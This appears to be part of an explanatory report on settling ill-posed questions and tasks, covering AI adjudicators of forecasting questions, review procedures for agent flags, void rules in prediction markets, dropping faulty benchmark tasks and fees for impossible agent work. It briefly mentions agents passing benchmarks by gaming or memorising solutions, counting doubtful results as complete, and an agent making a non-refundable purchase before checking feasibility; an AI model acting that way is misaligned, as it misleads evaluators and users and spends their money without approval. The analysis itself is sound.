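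Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, below that of every model working alone. Models that were confidently wrong persuaded others to abandon correct answers. UMA's public debate may carry a similar risk, since its voters also have a financial reason to join the expected majority. It therefore seems sensible for reviewers, human or AI, to record a verdict before they see anyone else's.

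The models were much more useful for sorting questions. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. The study proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. By these figures, about 12 of the roughly 560 questions settled automatically would be wrong, while the models' vote would be right on only about 71% of the others. At 13 minutes per question, the average in Bosse and colleagues' human check, people would need about 136 hours for the remaining questions instead of 258 for the whole set.

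Every question in that test had a Yes or No outcome, so the test couldn't show whether the models would recognize an ill-posed one. Bosse and colleagues found that their AI adjudicators rarely did. They used three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro to settle their 1,499 forecasting questions, and brought in a fourth agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, when the three disagreed. The fourth agent annulled five questions, while the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

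In the sample of 100 questions that an expert also resolved, the full system caught only one of the three that should have been annulled. Its other two errors were ordinary wrong answers, one Yes and one No. If 3.9% of all the questions were ill-posed, as Bosse and colleagues estimated, about 58 needed annulment and the system missed more than 50 of them.

They attribute this to a bias in Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed those sources. The order of the steps made the problem worse, because the fourth agent saw only the 131 questions on which the first three disagreed. If all three ignored a missing source and guessed the same answer, the question never reached the agent that might have annulled it.

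Agreement between models is therefore a poor test of whether a question is well-posed. Before asking for an outcome, an author should have a separate agent find the permitted source and quote the required figure from it. If the agent can't, the question should go to a person, however confident the other models are. Newer models may be less reluctant to annul, which an author can check by including questions known to be ill-posed.

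### A procedure for AI tasks

The task's author should save the original instructions, tests, files and tool settings, and save each change as a new numbered version instead of overwriting the old one. Nechepurenko recommends that markets keep the initial rules and every authorized update, and record their order relative to proposals and disputes. Each version should have a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that reveals later edits. The task's author should state in advance whether updates apply to work already under way.

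**Record what the answerer saw.** The latest version on the author's computer may not be the one the agent used. This log is for an invented task in which a user wants an agent to remove duplicates from a customer list:

| Time | Event | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The user asks the agent to remove duplicate customers. | Version 1, the files, and the agent's tools and permissions |
| 9:10 | The agent points out that the instructions don't say whether two people at one address are duplicates. | The flag and the sentence it refers to |
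| 9:20 | With no reply, the agent decides to treat them as separate customers. | The assumption |
| 10:30 | The user adds that each address should appear only once. | Version 2, and when the agent received it |
| 11:00 | The agent submits a list with two people at some addresses. | The result and the last version the agent had read |

The flag was correct because version 1 allowed both readings, and version 2 doesn't change that. If the agent received the new instruction at 10:30 and ignored it, the last half hour of work was its own mistake. If the software never delivered it, the agent did nothing wrong. An adjudicator who saw only version 2 and the final list would blame the agent in both cases.

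**Someone without a stake should confirm the flag.** The reviewer should not be the task's author, work for the developer of the flagged model or know which model raised the flag. They should receive the same fee whatever they decide. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other would recreate UMA's incentive to predict the majority.

The reviewer should read the task as the answerer saw it and decide whether the stated fault is there before seeing the author's explanation, which could make an ambiguous sentence seem clear. They also need to be able to say that the evidence is insufficient, so they don't have to choose between two answers they can't support.

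Two reviewers who work separately can catch some of each other's mistakes, and a third can rule when they disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the agent raised 78 flags. Two reviewers who each spent 13 minutes per flag would need about 34 hours. At the two hours per task that Dan and colleagues' engineers needed for code, they would need about 312 hours. An author with a smaller budget could use one reviewer for most flags and add a second for a random sample, which would show how often the first is wrong.

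AI models can reduce this work by gathering evidence, such as running the tests or confirming that a password is missing. They should not dismiss a flag just because several of them agree on an answer. A user with one small task won't hire an outside reviewer, but can keep the original instructions and ask a colleague to read them before blaming the agent.

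## Settling a task that has been voided

When an adjudicator rules that a question has no valid outcome, the platform has to decide what happens to the money or points at stake. Suppose one trader buys a Yes share for $0.80 and another buys the matching No share for $0.20. The price of Yes rises to $0.90, and then the adjudicator voids the market.

| Rule | Yes buyer | No buyer | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
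| Refund what each trader paid | $0 | $0 | Manifold, when it resolves a market as "N/A" |
| Split the dollar evenly | −$0.30 | +$0.30 | Polymarket, and Augur's first version |
| Pay the last market price, $0.90 for Yes | +$0.10 | −$0.10 | Kalshi, in some contracts |
| Pay a figure the adjudicator chooses, here $0.75 for Yes | −$0.05 | +$0.05 | Manifold's market creators, and Kalshi when data are missing |
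| Leave the question out of the record | No score | No score | Metaculus, which has no stakes to return |

Refunding both traders seems fairest, since neither gains or loses. This works well as long as both still hold the shares they first bought.

### Why refunds fail once shares change hands

An Augur guide, *Frequently Asked Questions*, explains the problem with an example. Alice puts up 100 ether and receives 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares. She sells the No shares to Bob for 30 ether, so her Yes shares have cost her 70. Bob sells the No shares to Carol for 50 and leaves. If the market is then voided, Alice should get back 70 ether and Carol 50, but the pot holds only 100. The missing 20 is Bob's profit, which Augur cannot recover.

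According to Manifold's FAQ, an N/A resolution returns what traders spent and takes back any profit they made by selling early, even if this leaves them with a negative balance. Manifold can recover these profits because it controls every account and uses play money.

In *ZIP-9*, a design note for the blockchain prediction market Zeitgeist, Kliemann considered giving every buyer an extra token that returns their money if the market is voided. But a trader can cash out early only by handing in a complete set of tokens, including the one for a void. Someone who spent $5 has five void tokens, so they could recover their $5 early but would have to wait for any profit. Kliemann thought users would not accept this and instead chose void payouts fixed in advance, such as an equal amount for every outcome. Kliemann conceded that some traders would nearly always gain at others' expense under this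 approach.

A proposal on Manifold would let traders choose whether to buy this protection. In its example, 100 units of play money buy 274 Yes shares without protection, or 190 with it. The protection is expensive there because the example starts with Yes, No and a void equally likely.

A Michigan court order raised the same problem in July 2026, when it required Kalshi to have certain sports trades by people in the state "voided, cancelled and refunded". The state objected to the contracts as unlicensed gambling, not because of their wording. Le Riche and Randall (2026), in *CFTC Stays Kalshi Emergency Rule, Directs Exchange to Honor Trades*, point out that a bookmaker can easily cancel a bet because it is the other party to every bet. A Kalshi contract may have had several owners, and the order didn't say what should happen to those who had already sold.

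Kalshi planned to sell the affected positions at the market price and make up any loss from its own funds. It could afford this because the order covered few positions, according to Kalshi's *DCM Notice of Market Emergency and Emergency Rule Filing* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, blocked the plan and told Kalshi to settle the trades normally.

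One reason the CFTC gave in its *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) was that traders may hold related contracts elsewhere. Refunding one trade may therefore not restore a trader's overall position. Suppose a trader buys Yes for $0.60 on one exchange and No on the same event for $0.35 on another. They have spent $0.95 and will collect $1 whether or not the event occurs. If the first exchange voids its market and the event then occurs, they get back the $0.60 but lose the $0.35.

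### How the rule changes prices beforehand

Traders who know how a platform treats voids will allow for it in what they pay. Let v be the chance of a void and p the chance of Yes if there is no void. Ignoring fees and interest, the fair price of a Yes share under an even split is:

v × 0.50 + (1 − v) × p

If v is 10% and p is 90%, this gives 0.05 + 0.81, or $0.86. With refunds, a buyer who pays P gets P back if the market is voided, so the fair price satisfies P = vP + (1 − v)p, which simplifies to P = p, or $0.90.

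The next table uses the same 10% chance of a void. Its last column covers the rule in Augur's second version, which pays only holders of shares in the Invalid outcome after a void.

| Chance of Yes if there is no void | Fair price under refunds | Under an even split | If only Invalid shares pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.90 | $0.86 | $0.81 |
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.45 |
| 2% | $0.02 | $0.068 | $0.018 |

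An even split distorts the prices of long shots the most. Reading the $0.068 price as a probability would make the 2% event seem more than three times as likely as it is. The effect is tiny for most questions on Polymarket, where only about 0.4% of markets settle in an unusual way. At that rate, a contract on the 2% event would cost about $0.022. The distortion matters when the wording is visibly bad, and a reader can correct for it only with a separate estimate of v.

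The fair price for the last buyer is the same whether a voided market gives refunds or settles at the last market price, but settling at the last price gives traders a reason to move it. A trader with 10,000 Yes shares who pushes the price up by five cents just before a void gains $500, minus the cost of moving the price. Kalshi's rules address this by letting the exchange set aside a last price it considers unfair.

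The refund calculation also assumes that a void is equally likely whether the answer would have been Yes or No, which is often false. Suppose the two answers are equally likely, but the adjudicator voids half of the markets that should have resolved No and none of the others. Of every 100 markets, 50 resolve Yes, 25 resolve No and 25 return everyone's money. The fair price of Yes is then 50/75, or about $0.67, even though the event has a 50% chance.

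### Manifold's debate over "N/A"

Manifold's users have argued about this at length. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user called dreev describes how a market's creator could exploit refunds. The creator opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on Yes. The creator wins if aliens come. Otherwise, the creator points out that nobody specified extraterrestrial aliens and suggests that it would be fair to refund everyone.

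Ordinary traders can do something similar. Another user describes a bettor who notices an ambiguity and, instead of asking about it, bets on whichever side pays more, planning to demand N/A if the creator rules the other way. Suppose such a bettor buys Yes at $0.20 when the real chance is 10%, which should lose them ten cents a share on average. If they can get half of their losing bets voided, they lose only one cent, and the people on the other side of those bets lose their winnings. Metaculus discourages such late complaints by demanding stronger evidence if nobody raised the fault while the question was open.

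Refunds can bias a market even when everyone is honest. dreev gives the example of a market on whether its creator will be happy with a virtual reality headset. If a low market price persuades the creator not to buy the headset, the market resolves N/A and traders get refunds. A trader who expects the creator to regret the purchase has little reason to bet on No. They get only a refund if they're right and the market price falls, but they lose money if they're wrong. The market price therefore stays too high, and the creator may buy a headset they won't like.

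Settling at the market price if the creator doesn't buy the headset would reward pessimists, but a rich trader could then push the price down to 1% and profit from the settlement. dreev thinks such manipulation is too risky to try in practice, since the creator might buy the headset anyway.

When an event has partly happened, dreev prefers to settle the market at a percentage, such as 75% Yes. This gives some reward to traders who were nearly right, but it also gives the creator a great deal of discretion, which is a problem if the creator has bet. Under a proposal in an older version of the discussion on Manifold, a panel of moderators would start from the market price and depart from it only if another figure seemed fairer. One user thought a panel would generally improve on Manifold's existing policy, but objected that the market price isn't a fair estimate when traders have long expected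 the settlement to be based on it.

N/A is easiest to defend when a market is disrupted by an event that has little to do with the question. The racehorse Forte was withdrawn on the morning of the 2023 Kentucky Derby, and users disagreed about how to settle a market on whether he would win. One thought that most bettors had meant "if he runs" and noted that voiding is normal in horse racing. Another thought the answer was clearly No. If, to use invented numbers, Forte had a 90% chance of running and a 30% chance of winning if he ran, a Yes share would be worth $0.30 under the first reading and $0.27 under the second. Both questions are reasonable, and the author only has to say which one they are asking.

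dreev accepts N/A when the rules provide for it in advance, as long as the condition doesn't favour one side. Metaculus does this routinely with pairs of conditional questions. It might ask for the chance of some event if it rains today and the chance if it doesn't, then annul whichever question turns out to have a false premise. It also warns against questions that can realistically end only in Yes or annulment, where a forecaster can safely say 99% without knowing anything about the subject.

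Only moderators and staff can now resolve a Manifold market N/A. Under its moderators' guide, when the criteria are unclear and the creator can't be reached, three moderators settle the market if they all agree which way it leans. Otherwise they resolve it N/A.

### Kalshi's contract on Iran's supreme leader

Kalshi's most disputed settlement of 2026 shows how much money can depend on the rule. The exchange offered contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out as Supreme Leader" by various dates. On February 28, US and Israeli strikes on Iran killed him. Trading in the Kalshi market totalled more than $54 million, according to WYSU's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026).

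Many people who held Yes in Kalshi's market on whether Khamenei would leave office expected a dollar a share. Under the rules, which *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* reproduces, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last traded price before his death if he left office solely because he died. Kalshi said the exception was meant to stop people profiting from a death, because US exchanges may not list markets that settle directly on one. Polymarket's offshore market had no such exception and resolved to Yes.

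Kalshi took the first strike, at 1:14 a.m. Eastern Time, as the time of death. The contract for the end of February had last traded at about two cents, so its holders received two cents for an event that happened before the deadline. For the April 1 deadline, the price was $0.29. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026) gives one trader's position in that contract, 1,436 Yes shares, which makes it possible to compare the rules on a real holding:

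| Settlement | Payout on 1,436 Yes shares |
|---|---|
| Resolve to Yes | $1,436.00 |
| Even split | $718.00 |
| Refund | $574.75 |
| Last traded price, as Kalshi paid | $416.44 |

The refund figure is the cost before fees that Kalshi reportedly gave the trader, Itay Golan. Elsewhere the complaint puts it at about $590.

Kalshi also returned all trading fees and reimbursed people who had bought after the death at a higher price. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote that no user would lose a dollar. That can't have been true of everyone, since a person who bought the April contract at $0.40 before the strikes received $0.29.

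Technically, Kalshi settled the market under an existing contract rule rather than annulling it, and the rule was fairly clear to anyone who read it. But the market's title left out the exception for death, and Kalshi kept promoting the market on the day of the strikes while unconfirmed reports of Khamenei's death circulated. Traders who knew the rule should have priced only the chance that he would leave some other way, while those who read only the title would have added the chance that he would die. The last price combined both readings, so the confusion helped determine what everyone was paid.

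Traders filed at least two class actions in March, beginning with the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026). DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi moved to include in its general rulebook the rule that markets settle at the last price before a death. That makes the rule more official, but a trader who didn't read the contract's own rules is unlikely to read the rulebook. Putting "other than by death" in the contract's title would have done more to inform traders.

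### Dropping faulty tasks from a benchmark

A benchmark has no stakes to refund, so its author can void a task by leaving it out of the score. This can change which system comes first. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are faulty. Agent A passes 720 of the sound tasks and 10 of the faulty ones, while Agent B passes 675 of the sound tasks and 60 of the faulty ones. Agent B leads by 735 to 730 when every task counts, but Agent A leads by 720 to 675 when the faulty tasks are voided.

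| Treatment of the 100 faulty tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as graded | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| Remove all of them | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Give both agents half credit for each | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Remove only the 40 that B failed | 75.0% to 76.0% | 76.6% |

B leads by half a percentage point when every task is counted, but A leads by five points when the faulty tasks are excluded. B's extra passes on those tasks could come from remembering solutions, gaming the benchmark or guessing well what the task writers forgot to say. Guessing well might help a user who gives vague instructions, but the benchmark wasn't meant to measure it. A leads under any rule that gives both agents the same credit on the faulty tasks. Half credit, the equivalent of an even split in a prediction market, narrows A's lead slightly compared with excluding those tasks.

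The last row shows the dangerous case, in which B's developer reviews the tasks that B failed, finds 40 that are faulty, and has them removed. All 40 complaints are correct, but B retakes the lead because its 60 passes on faulty tasks still count. (A's score is a range because it depends on how many of its 10 passes on faulty tasks were among the 40 removed.) If the reviewers also wrongly void 5% of the 225 sound tasks that B failed, B gains almost another percentage point.

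This is the same bias as in a market that is voided only when the answer would have been No. An author can avoid it by auditing every task, or a random sample, without telling the reviewers which systems passed. An author who can afford to investigate only suspicious results should include passes and failures from all the systems being compared.

The author can't know in advance which tasks will prove faulty, but can publish the procedure for dealing with them. The procedure should specify what counts as a fault, who confirms it, and that a removal applies to every system, including those tested earlier. Rescoring takes little work when tasks are only removed, because the author can recalculate old scores from saved results.

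Without a rule, everyone can work out which treatment favours them and then argue for it. In the example, B's developer would want to keep the original scores, A's would want to remove the faulty tasks, and both could give respectable reasons. The author may be tempted to do the same, particularly if one of the systems is their own.

A fixed rule will sometimes fit badly. If 60 of a benchmark's 80 database tasks are faulty, removing them leaves a benchmark that hardly tests databases, and replacing them would be better. The author can plan for this by setting a limit in advance, such as replacing tasks whenever a subject loses more than a quarter of them. Publishing the scores from before and after the removal also lets readers see how much the ranking depends on it.

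### Who pays for an agent's work on an impossible request?

An agent's fee is easier to refund than a share in a market, because the user and the agent's developer remain the only parties to the sale. The question to settle is whether the developer owes the refund.

US construction law has long dealt with a similar question. In *Dermott v. Jones* (1864), the Supreme Court held a builder to his promise of a finished building, even though a hidden soil defect had made it unsound, because he could have excluded that risk. The CFTC quoted that case when it blocked Kalshi's plan. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Court sided with a contractor who had followed the government's plans for a dry dock. An owner who supplies the plans is generally responsible for their defects.

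This suggests that who pays for an AI agent's work on a voided task should depend on what each side specified. If a user insists on a particular database that turns out not to exist, the user supplied the faulty plan and should pay for a reasonable amount of work. If a developer sells a finished result and leaves the method to the agent, the developer takes on more of the risk. In both cases, the agent is at fault if it keeps working after it has found the obstacle.

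A developer's pricing can determine who bears the cost of a voided task before anyone considers who was at fault. If the developer charges by tokens or time, the user pays for every failed attempt, and the developer earns more when the agent is slow to give up. If the user pays only for completed tasks, the developer bears the cost of impossible ones. The developer then has a reason to stop early, but also to accept only easy requests or to count doubtful results as complete.

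Checking feasibility first, for a small fee, prevents some wasted attempts. Suppose a check costs $0.50, a full attempt costs $10, and the check catches 80% of impossible requests. If 10 requests in 100 are impossible, checking all 100 costs $50 and prevents eight useless attempts that would have cost $80. The check saves money once more than about 6% of requests are impossible, assuming it rarely rejects a feasible one. The developer could keep the fee when the agent correctly reports a fault, so that the developer still earns something for an honest report.

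The contract must also cover partly useful work. Suppose an agent translates 60 product pages and then finds that it can't publish them. If the user still wants the translations, the user should pay for them. If the user has no use for unpublished text, who pays depends on whether the agent could have checked its permission to publish before translating.

Refunding the fee doesn't undo what an agent has bought or sent. Suppose a user asks for a flight and a hotel for $900 in total. The agent buys a non-refundable flight for $500 and then finds that the cheapest hotel costs $600. Returning a $5 fee would leave the user with a $500 ticket they may not want. The agent could have looked up both prices before buying anything, which is a good reason to charge the developer for the ticket. A developer who doesn't want that risk could have the agent ask for approval before any non-refundable purchase.
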